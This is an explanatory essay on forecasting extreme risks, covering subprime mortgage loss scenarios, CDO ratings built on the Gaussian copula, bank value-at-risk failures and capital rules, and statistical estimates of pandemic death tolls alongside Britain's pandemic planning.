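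Analysts at several banks made forecasts conditional on house prices before the crisis. In August 2005, Lehman Brothers published one for a typical pool of that year's subprime loans. It covered five paths for house prices and gave a probability for each.

| Scenario | Growth in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
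| Base | Slowing to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% a year for three years, then 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The meltdown scenario in the table follows the path given in the section on analysts' reports in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, a fall of about 14% over three years. The paper's introduction misleadingly describes it as a fall of 5% over the life of the deal. Prices actually fell slightly faster than in the scenario. By late 2008, the market price of insurance on similar securities implied a loss of 18.3%, close to Lehman's 17.1%. By 2012, the forecast loss had risen to about 22%.

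JPMorgan's figures were about as accurate. Its estimates implied that after a 20% fall in prices, roughly what had happened by May 2008, 35% of loans would be behind on payments and losses would have reached 4%. The actual figures were 39% and 4.27%. The main exception was the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which predicted lifetime losses of 5.8% if prices fell by 30% for half the pool and 10% for the other half. That was less than half what another bank's analysts calculated for the same scenario.

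Lehman's probabilities give an expected loss of

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 ≈ 6.0%.

If the meltdown gets a weight of 25% and the weights on the other four scenarios shrink in proportion, the expected loss rises to 8.3%. At 50%, it is 11.3%. The expected loss rises slowly because the other scenarios also involve losses. But it is the wrong figure for someone holding the highest-rated securities. Lower-rated securities absorbed the first losses, and only the meltdown threatened the highest-rated ones, so their holders' chance of trouble was the weight on the meltdown.

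Even 5% was a high probability by banks' own standards. Banks commonly aimed for an A credit rating, and historically only 0.24% of companies with that rating had defaulted within three years. A bank with that target should have prepared for an event that its analysts considered twenty times more likely than such a default. Lehman's analysts did not discuss what the meltdown would do, although their own tables implied widespread defaults.

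It is harder to tell whether the 5% probability was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the scenarios look optimistic as a set. Together, they gave an 80% chance that prices would keep rising by about 5% a year or more. The economist Robert Shiller calculated that American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Analysts at another bank called a national fall a remote risk because prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1972. A rival bank's analysts replied that this was true only before adjusting for inflation, and that real prices had fallen many times.

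House prices are probably harder to predict than the mortgage losses that would follow from a given change in prices. In a post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan took the opposite view, wondering how experts could get the hard question, about losses, right and the easy one, about prices, wrong. Losses for a given change in prices depend on loan terms and borrowers' equity, and data on thousands of loans bear on both. Prices depend on the whole economy and on what other buyers expect. JPMorgan's analysts kept getting prices wrong even while they were falling. In September 2007, they headed an update "Near the bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation), and the next one, in November, began with "UGLY!"

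### One model and two sets of data

A simple statistical model could have warned banks about prices, depending on which data they used. Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, imagined a risk manager who fits a basic model to the figures available in mid-2005:

yₜ = a + ρ·yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the percentage change in house prices in one quarter, yₜ₋₁ is the change in the previous quarter, and a is a constant. The coefficient ρ measures how strongly growth persists from one quarter to the next, and ε is a random shock, which Löffler drew from a bell curve. He simulated 100,000 price paths up to the third quarter of 2008. The 1% worst case is the price level that only 1% of the paths fell below.

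Löffler first used the Case/Shiller index of national house prices, which began in 1987. The estimate of ρ was 0.918, which means that about 71% of any unusual growth remains a year later, so the model projects much of the 2005 boom into the future. Even the 0.1% worst case showed prices merely flattening, with small declines after three years. A standard test failed to rule out that price growth would accelerate without limit. Löffler argued that a careful manager would have distrusted such a model and looked for a longer record.

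Löffler found one, an index from the federal housing regulator that began in 1975, and adjusted it for inflation. With this index, ρ was 0.527, so only about 8% of unusual growth remained after a year. The 1% worst case for the third quarter of 2008 was 2% below the level that prices actually reached. He then varied the method.

| Version, all using data since 1975 | 1% worst case compared with the actual level |
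|---|---|
| Simple model, adjusted for inflation | 2% below |
| Same, allowing for uncertain estimates and shocks that do not follow a bell curve | 3.2% below |
| Complex model, the best of 50 by a standard criterion | 14% below |
| Simple model, not adjusted for inflation | 0.3% above |
| Inflation-adjusted worst case, converted back using expected inflation | 6% below |

The version without an inflation adjustment was slightly milder than what happened. This matters because mortgage debts are fixed in dollars, so a borrower's equity depends on the unadjusted price. The last row looks more favorable to Löffler's case, but it uses an inflation forecast from a 2008 survey, which nobody had in 2005.

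Löffler also examined the stress test of Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company that collapsed in 2008. Fannie Mae assumed that house prices would drop by 5% at once and then return to a long-run growth path. The recovery makes the scenario mild, with prices after three years higher than in the model's 3% worst case. Fannie Mae said it wanted enough capital for an AA rating, which corresponds to a chance of default below 0.1% over three years. Löffler calculated that its test was good enough only for a BB+ rating, where the chance is 3.6%.

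In Löffler's worst cases, prices start falling in 2005, but real prices kept rising into 2006. He therefore drew a band around the actual path, 2% either side at first and 3.5% at the end, and found that 0.25% of the simulations stayed inside it. That nearly matches the default rate of A-rated companies, so he concluded that banks should have considered such a path. This is weak evidence, because he could have changed the probability by changing the width of the band.

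Löffler concluded that the models were not to blame, and that either risk managers had failed to use them properly or their bosses had ignored the results. His results support a more limited conclusion. Both versions of the simple model assume bell-curve shocks, so their results differ because of the data. But the two datasets differ in index, starting date and inflation adjustment, and he did not separate the effects. The longer index also recorded a milder crash, with a real fall of 3.3% in its worst quarter up to late 2008, against 6.9% on the Case/Shiller index. He did not examine any bank's internal records, so he could not show whether anyone had run such a model and been ignored.

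### Shared optimism or bad incentives

Foote and colleagues think the crisis came from a belief, shared by borrowers, lenders and investors, that house prices would keep rising. Anyone who believed this had little reason to worry about a borrower's income, because the house would cover the debt. They reject the claim that mortgage insiders knowingly passed bad loans to ignorant outsiders. Investors received data on every loan in a pool, including whether anyone had checked the borrower's income. Insiders also lost heavily. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which had both owned subprime lenders, had lost $42.9 billion and $37.1 billion by June 2008. The biggest winner, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, had never traded mortgages before. He made $15 billion after noticing that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-run trend.

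Other economists give incentives a larger role. Deborah Lucas, in a comment published with Gerardi and colleagues' paper, called analysts' reports "a sales tool". A bank selling mortgage securities could hardly publish a high probability of a crash. She also noted that by 2004 investors were accepting less than half the usual extra interest on risky company debt, even as companies issued more of it. This suggested to her that investors knew the risks and took them deliberately. In the discussion of the paper, Charles Schultze observed that someone who collects bonuses for four or five good years and misses one or two in bad years has reason to take the risk.

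The banks' heavy losses are strong evidence against the story of deceitful insiders but only weak evidence against Schultze's, because employees could keep their bonuses even after the banks lost money. How these people used their own savings is better evidence. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put large sums into the firm's two mortgage funds that failed in 2007. Foote and colleagues also cite research showing that managers who worked on mortgage securities were as likely as anyone else to buy a house at the peak. They seem to have believed their own forecasts. Incentives may still explain why so few of them tested those forecasts, and Foote and colleagues concede that employees who saw the danger may have had little reason to speak up.

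A short reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that widespread error does not excuse the regulators, who let households bet several times their wealth on a market they could not be expected to understand.

### Who warned, and how often such warnings had failed

*Reasonable People Did Disagree* (Gerardi, Foote and Willen, 2010) reviews what economists wrote about house prices during the boom. Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, called the boom a bubble in 2002. Real house prices had risen by almost 30% in seven years while real rents had risen by about 10%, and more rental homes stood empty than at any time on record. In 2003, Karl Case and Robert Shiller surveyed recent buyers in four areas. The average price rise they expected over the next decade ranged from 11.7% to 15.7% a year, depending on the area, which would triple or quadruple a house's value. By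 2005, Shiller, the economist Paul Krugman and *The Economist* were all warning of a crash.

Economists who called housing overvalued were in a minority. Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai found "little evidence of a housing bubble" at the end of 2004, after allowing for interest rates and taxes. In 2006, Margaret and Gary Smith compared house prices with rents in ten areas and judged only one clearly overpriced. Most economists took no position. They had been taught that prices already reflect what investors know, so anyone who called housing overvalued had to explain why investors were not already betting against it.

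Some of the warnings also rested on doubtful reasoning. Krugman expected bubbles on the coasts, where zoning and a lack of land make building difficult. Yet Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land, were the markets that looked most like bubbles.

Krugman later wrote that the evidence had "just screamed bubble". The same three economists replied in the Atlanta Fed's *Answering the bloggers* (2010) that large price rises had not always ended in a crash. Real house prices rose by 60% between 1942 and 1947 and then stayed roughly flat for half a century. Krugman also called Southern California's late-1980s boom a bubble. Prices there fell afterwards, but even after the crash of 2006 to 2009, Californian prices were about 20% above their late-1980s peak.

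Gerardi and colleagues reported in their 2010 review that many who predicted a crash had done so years too early and lost credibility, but they did not count the failed warnings. Without that count, nobody can work out how often such warnings came true, or how much weight one deserved in 2005. Baker correctly predicted the crash, but prices kept rising for four more years. A bank that acted on the warning in 2002 would have given up those years of profits while its competitors went on lending.

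## Credit ratings and bank risk models in the subprime crisis

Even in the meltdown scenario that Lehman's analysts thought unlikely, a pool of subprime loans lost only about 17%. That loss is too small to explain why securities with the highest credit rating ended up as junk, which had more to do with how banks built the securities and the models that rating agencies used to grade them.

### Making safe securities out of risky loans

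*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates the construction with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If defaults are independent, that happens in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases, so the senior tranche is a tenth as likely to fail as either bond. The junior tranche carries the rest of the risk and fails 19% of the time.

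If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and the bank has gained nothing. Between these extremes, the chance that both default is

P(both default) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the default correlation, which is 0 if the defaults are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With p at 10% and a correlation of 0.2, the senior tranche fails 2.8% of the time. An investor who assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of nearly three, without having misjudged either bond.

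In larger pools, a larger share of the tranches is safer than the bonds. With three bonds and three tranches, the tranches fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time if defaults are independent, so two of the three are safer than the bonds. Banks could also pool the junior tranches again. Two junior tranches from separate two-bond pools each fail 19% of the time, but a senior claim on the pair fails only when both do, which is 3.6% of the time. A security made by dividing a pool into tranches is a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared.

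About 60% of the world's structured securities had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

### The Gaussian copula

For a century, rating agencies had mostly graded companies one at a time, so they could ignore correlation. To rate a tranche, they needed the chance that many loans would default together. The three big agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, all sold rating software that used versions of the same method, the Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

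1. The computer gives each loan a random score from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. A loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off. If each loan should default 5% of the time, the cut-off is −1.645.
3. The scores are linked, because each one is a mixture of a part M that all the loans share, such as the state of the economy, and a part e that belongs to the loan alone: score = √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·e. Here ρ is the correlation between any two scores.
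4. The computer repeats the draw many thousands of times, counts the defaults each time, and works out what each tranche loses.

This is convenient because a single number, ρ, controls how often loans default together. But years of rising house prices contain few defaults from which to estimate ρ. The bell curve also makes the link between two scores fade as they get more extreme, unless ρ is exactly 1, so a correlation that fits ordinary years can make mass defaults look much too rare.

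### Small errors in securities built from securities

Coval and colleagues tested how much the ratings depended on such inputs by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of a bond that defaulted. They set the correlation between bonds in the same pool at 0.20 and made the pools independent.

Each pool had three tranches. The junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle or "mezzanine" tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed losses above 12%. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided it at 6% and 12% again. They rated each tranche by comparing its simulated chance of a loss with the historical default rates of rated bonds.

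The original mezzanine tranche had a 2.07% chance of a loss and was rated BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. When 40 of these tranches were pooled, 94% of the new pool was rated AAA. The table shows how the ratings, without their pluses and minuses, changed when one input was changed at a time.

| Tranche | Starting inputs | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | Default rate 12.5% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
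|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| Senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | B | C |
| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

Doubling the default rate to 10% cut the expected payoff of the original senior tranche by 0.01%, that of the original mezzanine tranche by 8%, and that of the CDO-squared mezzanine tranche by half. The original senior tranche lost so little because it takes no losses until more than 24 of the 100 bonds default. The CDO-squared is more sensitive because it contains only mezzanine tranches, each of which loses all its value as its pool's losses rise from 6% to 12%.

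Ratings also separate very small differences in default risk. In Fitch's historical figures, annual default rates across the ten investment grades range from 0.02% to 0.75%. The rates for AAA and A differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody could estimate the risk of a new kind of mortgage that precisely.

The published results in the correlation columns do not match the stated correlation of 0.20. With that correlation, the formula above gives the junior tranche about an 85% chance of a loss and the mezzanine tranche about 9%. Coval and colleagues report 97.52% and 2.07%, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.04 produces. They may have used 0.20 as the weight on the shared part M, where the formula has the square root of ρ. If so, the last two columns show correlations of 0.16 and 0.36, which are large changes at four and nine times the starting value. But the CDO-squared mezzanine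 tranche would also have deserved its AAA rating only if the correlation was close to 0.04, since it rated B at 0.16.

The assumption of independent pools was also optimistic, because subprime pools all depended on American house prices. If all 40 pools suffered identical losses, combining their mezzanine tranches would barely reduce risk, and even the CDO-squared senior tranche would lose money in about 1% of cases, roughly ten times what a AAA rating allows over five years.

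### What happened to the ratings

Many of the CDOs that banks sold before the crisis were in effect CDO-squareds, because they held tranches of mortgage pools rather than the mortgages themselves. The share of CDOs with other structured securities as collateral rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006, by value. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar assets in 2007, and rating agencies later cut 27 of them to junk. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of all the tranches of such CDOs it had rated, and 14% of those initially rated AAA. By August 2008, an index of 20 subprime securities initially rated BBB had fallen from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5, so a CDO made of such securities was almost certain to fail.

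All the inputs were too optimistic. More borrowers defaulted than the agencies expected, foreclosed houses sold for less, and defaults clustered because the loans in a pool were often made in the same places and years. The agencies had little reason to look for more pessimistic inputs. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured securities, more than from rating corporate bonds.

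Even an accurate rating measures how much an investor should expect to lose, but not when. Coval and colleagues compare a senior tranche with a catastrophe bond, which defaults if, say, a hurricane strikes, whether the economy is in a boom or a recession. A large pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so a senior tranche on it defaults mainly in a severe recession, when investors' other assets are also losing value. Buyers of senior tranches were therefore insuring other people against an economic collapse. Coval and colleagues found that the extra interest these buyers earned was far too low for that risk.

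### Moves of 25 standard deviations

Banks' own measures of trading risk also failed. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) reports that UBS's daily losses never exceeded its value at risk in 2006 but did so on 29 days in 2007. Losses should exceed a 99% value at risk on only two or three days a year, and even a 95% one on only about 13.

In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How unlucky is 25-sigma?* that a bell curve implies one such day in about 10¹³⁵ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years.

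A power law with an exponent of 3, set to give the same odds of a three-standard-deviation loss as the bell curve, predicts a 25-standard-deviation loss about once in 430,000 trading days. That makes such a loss about 10¹³² times more likely under the power law than under the bell curve. After one such day, even an analyst who had been a million times more confident in the bell curve than in the power law would have to abandon the bell curve.

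A fatter tail cannot explain several such days in a row either. If days are independent, even this power law gives two in succession only about once in 700 million years. More likely, the standard deviation was too low because it came from a calm period. If volatility had risen eightfold, a "25-standard-deviation" day would really have been about a three-standard-deviation day.

### Endogenous risk

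Volatility can jump like that because traders react to one another. Economists such as Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create through their own responses.

A bank might limit its daily 99% value at risk to $10 million. If daily returns follow a bell curve, this value at risk is 2.33 times their standard deviation times the size of the position, so with a standard deviation of 1% the bank can hold about $430 million of shares. If the measured standard deviation rises to 2% after a bad week, a bank holding that much has to sell half its shares to get down to the new maximum of about $215 million.

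One bank can do this without much trouble. If ten banks hold the same shares and use the same model, they all have to sell at once, and more than $2 billion of shares hits a falling market. The price drops further, which raises the measured standard deviation again, and the limits force another round of sales. By following the same model, the banks have together caused a loss that was nearly impossible according to that model.

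Stulz makes the related criticism that standard risk models treat market returns as independent of what the firm does and do not account for other firms that may hold the same positions. He thinks this is acceptable for many firms but not for one large enough to move prices. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than $3.5 billion in 1998. The fund had sold so many options on share indices that it could barely change its position once the crisis began. One of its partners said that correlations they had thought extremely small suddenly became large.

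Accounting rules can strengthen the effect. When banks have to value securities at market prices, one bank's reported loss can force others to mark down similar holdings and sell. It is hard to measure how much of the damage in 2007 and 2008 came from such selling, because a fall in house prices would have hit all the banks at once anyway.

### Whether a large loss proves a mistake

Stulz argued that the losses of 2007 and 2008 did not prove that risk management had failed. He imagines a fund with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. Its expected return is 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 70, or 24.05%. If the managers know these exact odds and take the bet, they have measured the risk perfectly, even if they lose. If the true chance of the loss were instead 25%, the expected return would be only 1.25%, less than the fund could earn on government bills, and the managers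 would have made a terrible mistake. The loss would be the same in both cases, so Stulz concludes that we can learn nothing from it about which case is true.

That goes too far, because the loss is some evidence of a mistake. It was 25 times more likely if its true chance was 25% than if it was 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now be 96% sure that the managers were wrong. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 that the managers were right should still believe them, but only at 4 to 1. Stulz's argument therefore holds for a model that gave the loss a modest probability, but not for the bell curve, under which the days Viniar described were 25-standard-deviation events.

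Stulz is more convincing when he argues that finding a failure requires examining what managers knew and did. He lists six kinds of failure. A firm may measure a known risk wrongly, leave a risk out, fail to tell its leaders, fail to monitor its positions, fail to control them, or choose the wrong measure. UBS's report to its shareholders describes at least two of these. In early 2007 the bank tried to add up its subprime holdings, but the total did not properly include its "super senior" tranches. The bank had hedged them, so its models treated them as having no risk. Staff also tried to present the exposure to management, but the reports were too complex, out of date or sent to the wrong people.

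In the 1990s Union Bank of Switzerland, one of UBS's predecessors, had left out a risk for a more mundane reason. It was building a system to combine the risks of all its traders, but one very profitable group used different computers, and management left the group out rather than disturb it. Soon afterwards the group's large losses helped push the bank into a merger.

House prices were a harder problem because there was no record of them falling while investors held large amounts of subprime securities, so banks had to rely on judgement, which is easy to overrule. Stulz asks why a bank would listen to a risk manager who wants to spend a lot of money working out the effects of a sharp fall that property experts think is unlikely. He argues that banks should plan for credible crises even when they consider them extremely improbable. Financial crises happen much more often than a highly rated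 bank is supposed to default, so the bank has to be able to survive one.

### New capital rules and stress tests

Governments have been slow to adopt the Basel Committee's switch from value at risk to expected shortfall. The Basel Committee (2026) reports that the revised market risk rules were in force in just over 40% of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2026, compared with about 85% for the revised credit risk rules. Nearly all members have said that banks must apply the remaining standards by April 2027.

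To keep its banks competitive, the European Union has postponed its version of the rules to 1 January 2027 and will soften it for the first three years, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, met strong opposition, and issued a new proposal in March 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month, as reported by Schroeder (2026) in *Bowman*. Michael Barr, another member of the Fed's board, refused to support the proposal. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), he objected that it would lower banks' capital when combined with changes to the Fed's stress tests.

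The change of measure may also matter less than it seems, because many banks will use the standard formula the rules allow instead of their own models. UBS and Bank of Montreal have both chosen the formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect only a few trading desks to use internal models, even if other regulators copy the softer American rules (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Banks that do use models still calculate expected shortfall from past prices. The Basel rules account for assets that take a long time to sell, but not for the effect of many banks selling them together.

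After the crisis, supervisors also began running stress tests. Each year the Fed designs a hypothetical severe recession and calculates what large banks would lose in it. The result helps set how much capital they must hold. The legal minimum for common equity is 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

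The test does not cover contagion, the extra damage if several large banks got into trouble at once. Barr (2025) pointed this out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, after the Fed proposed changes to the test in October 2025. He argued that the Fed should make up for this gap with cautious assumptions elsewhere, and that the proposal did the opposite. Had the Fed used its new models of credit, market and operational losses in the 2024 or 2025 test, the banks would have appeared to have about $115 billion more capital after the test's recession. According to the proposal, a new model of banks' income would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on the banks' own estimates.

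The Fed adopted changes to its stress tests on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against. Each year it will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models, and it will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028 (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Wallstreetcn). The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level. Banking associations welcomed the changes, arguing that public scrutiny makes the tests more accurate.

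Publication will probably expose some errors, but banks have little reason to report the ones that favour them. Barr expects them to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to spend less on models of their own. He calls the likely result a "model monoculture". Banks that rely on the same model would tend to hold the same assets, and in a crisis they would all try to sell them at once. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would use the tests to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, and no longer to set capital requirements. Banks would then gain much less from gaming the tests, but supervisors would need another way to decide how much capital banks need to withstand a severe recession.

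## The COVID-19 pandemic

Mortgage analysts in 2005 had not seen American house prices fall nationwide for decades, but governments had clear precedents for a pandemic. Influenza had caused three in the twentieth century, and since 2005 British officials had ranked another influenza pandemic as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. The pandemic that arrived in early 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. By March 2024, countries had reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives an estimate of about 22 million, which includes unreported deaths.

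### Fitting a curve to 72 epidemics

The record of past epidemics gives some idea of how bad the next one might be, though nobody could have used it to work out when COVID-19 would come. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which had then killed about 130,000. The median death toll was 76,000, but a few catastrophes raised the average to 4.9 million. The Black Death alone killed 137.5 million people, nearly 40% of all the deaths on the list.

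If a quantity has a finite average, the share of the largest case should shrink towards zero as the record grows. In the epidemic record it shows no sign of doing so. That points to a power law with an exponent below 1, which has no finite average. But a disease cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb proceeded in three steps:

1. They stretched the scale. Each death toll Y became Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)), where L is the lowest toll considered and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion. This barely changes any toll seen so far: the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. But half of humanity, 3.85 billion, becomes 5.3 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity.
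2. Since Z has no upper limit, they could apply ordinary extreme value theory to it. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. The tail exponent was 0.62.
3. They converted the fitted curve back into real deaths and calculated its average, which is now finite. They call it a "shadow mean", because it includes possible events that nobody has yet observed.

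With an exponent of 0.62, doubling the death toll of a large enough epidemic makes it only about 1.5 times rarer. On the fitted curve, an epidemic that has killed 1 million people has roughly a 30% chance of reaching 10 million and a 7% or 8% chance of reaching 100 million.

The infinite theoretical average means that one new epidemic can multiply an observed average that has looked stable for centuries, so a planner who relies on the past average will usually be too optimistic. It doesn't mean that anyone should expect infinite deaths.

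Cirillo and Taleb estimate a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold, compared with a mean of 13.9 million for the recorded ones. The estimate looks too low for their own curve, apparently because they used a scale parameter already reduced to account for epidemics below the threshold. With the parameter for the tail itself, their formula gives about 57 million. More than four-fifths of this figure comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, so it depends mostly on a part of the curve with no data.

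The exponent α is also uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb estimated its inverse, 1/α, at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. The average is finite if 1/α is below 1, only 1.2 standard errors below their estimate. They concede in a footnote that more data might bring the estimate below 1. But it stayed above 1 when they randomly altered every death toll by up to 20%, and when they removed up to seven epidemics from the list.

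### A different curve for the same epidemics

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral found that a log-normal distribution fits the death tolls of the same 72 epidemics at least as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the tolls follow a bell curve, so the tail eventually thins faster than a power law's and the average is finite. Clauset and Woodard had tried the same distribution on terrorist attacks.

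The log-normal fitted all 72 epidemics, while the power law was acceptable only above about 33,000 deaths. For the 21 deadliest epidemics, the power law did better on a standard test because the log-normal's extra parameter did not really improve the fit. But when Corral generated artificial epidemics from a log-normal, the power law usually did better for the largest of those too, so the test cannot show which curve is right. Corral also found that the power law's fitted exponent kept rising as he raised the threshold, which is expected with a log-normal but not with a true power law.

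Both curves are based on an incomplete list of epidemics. Between 735 and 1485 the list contains only the Black Death, while after 2000 it has about one epidemic every two years. Corral found ten Spanish epidemics missing from the list, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Removing epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for a list that leaves out the smaller and older ones. However, Corral got similar curves when he used only the years 1485 to 2000.

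Corral himself gives a theoretical argument for the power law. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and if it is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs out of people to infect. When deaths mount, people and governments reduce contact, which pushes R down towards 1. In a simple model with R at exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an exponent of one half. Real epidemics are more complicated, so the argument makes a power law plausible but doesn't show that epidemics follow one.

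The choice of curve affects the average most. Corral asked how many people an epidemic that has already killed 1 million should be expected to kill in total.

| Method | Expected final toll |
|---|---|
| Average of past epidemics that reached 1 million | About 20 million |
| Log-normal curve | 109 million |
| Power law with an exponent below 1 and no upper limit | Infinite |

COVID-19 ended up close to the first figure, but one outcome is almost no evidence of which average was right. The log-normal offers a planner little comfort either. Its average is finite, but it is five times higher than anything the record would suggest, and it too depends on disasters that have never happened. Corral agrees that the risks are enormous under both curves and that the power law is the more cautious choice. The disagreement matters for whether anyone should issue a single-figure forecast of a pandemic's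 toll, which later became a separate dispute, but it hardly affects whether to prepare.

### The chance of a pandemic in one lifetime

Neither analysis gives the chance of a pandemic in a particular year, which also depends on how often epidemics start. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated the frequency and intensity of epidemics from 395 that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and treatments later changed how epidemics ended. They defined intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, and its distribution again had a power-law tail, with an exponent of 0.71.

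The shape of this curve seemed stable over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the curve fixed and combined it with the number of epidemics in each 20-year period. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once every 400 years, compared with once every 91 years at the rate around 1918.

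In mid-2021 COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year by official counts. Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic at least that intense comes once in 59 years, which is a chance of 1.7% a year. If the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one in a life of 100 years is

1 − (1 − 1/59)^100 ≈ 0.82.

The figure in the paper's summary is much lower, at 38%. It is for a COVID-19 pandemic that nobody tried to stop, which Marani and colleagues assumed would have killed eight times as many people as the real one and would come once in 209 years. The figure would rise to 76% if new diseases emerged three times as often in the coming decades, which they say environmental change might cause.

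These figures are rough. On the published curve, an epidemic eight times as intense should be about 4.3 times rarer, but the return periods of 209 and 59 years differ by a factor of only 3.5. The journal issued a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Official counts also missed many deaths. If COVID-19 killed 22 million people over about three years, the same curve implies that such a pandemic happens roughly once in 125 years, and the chance of experiencing one in a lifetime falls to about 55%.

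### Why Britain planned for influenza

British officials had reached a similar view by a simpler method. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a briefing note put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It gave 750,000 deaths as a "reasonable worst case". The confidential National Risk Assessment for 2014, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has since released, rated the risk "very high", with the top score for impact and the second-highest for likelihood. The 2016 edition, which the inquiry also released, warned that pandemics significantly worse than the reasonable worst case were possible.

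Officials planned for one such scenario per type of risk, and for infectious disease they had two. Hallett's report compares them.

| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023, about a quarter of the deaths in the influenza scenario and more than a thousand times the deaths in the other scenario.

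Planners had good reason to focus on influenza. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. The mistake was in the second scenario, which the Department of Health based on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. SARS was much deadlier per case than COVID-19, but it did not spread widely through people without symptoms, so health workers could find and isolate the sick. The department's own expert committee had said another such outbreak was likely, but warned that nobody could yet estimate how likely or how large. Planners still assumed it would be the same size as the SARS outbreak.

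The two scenarios also led officials to prepare for opposite outcomes. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024) defines the influenza scenario as the emergence of a new influenza A virus. Up to half the population falls ill in this scenario, and the calculation excludes any government response. Officials therefore concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. In the other scenario, basic contact tracing stops the outbreak while it is small. Nobody planned for a disease as widespread as influenza that testing and tracing might slow, so Britain had no tracing system it could expand quickly.

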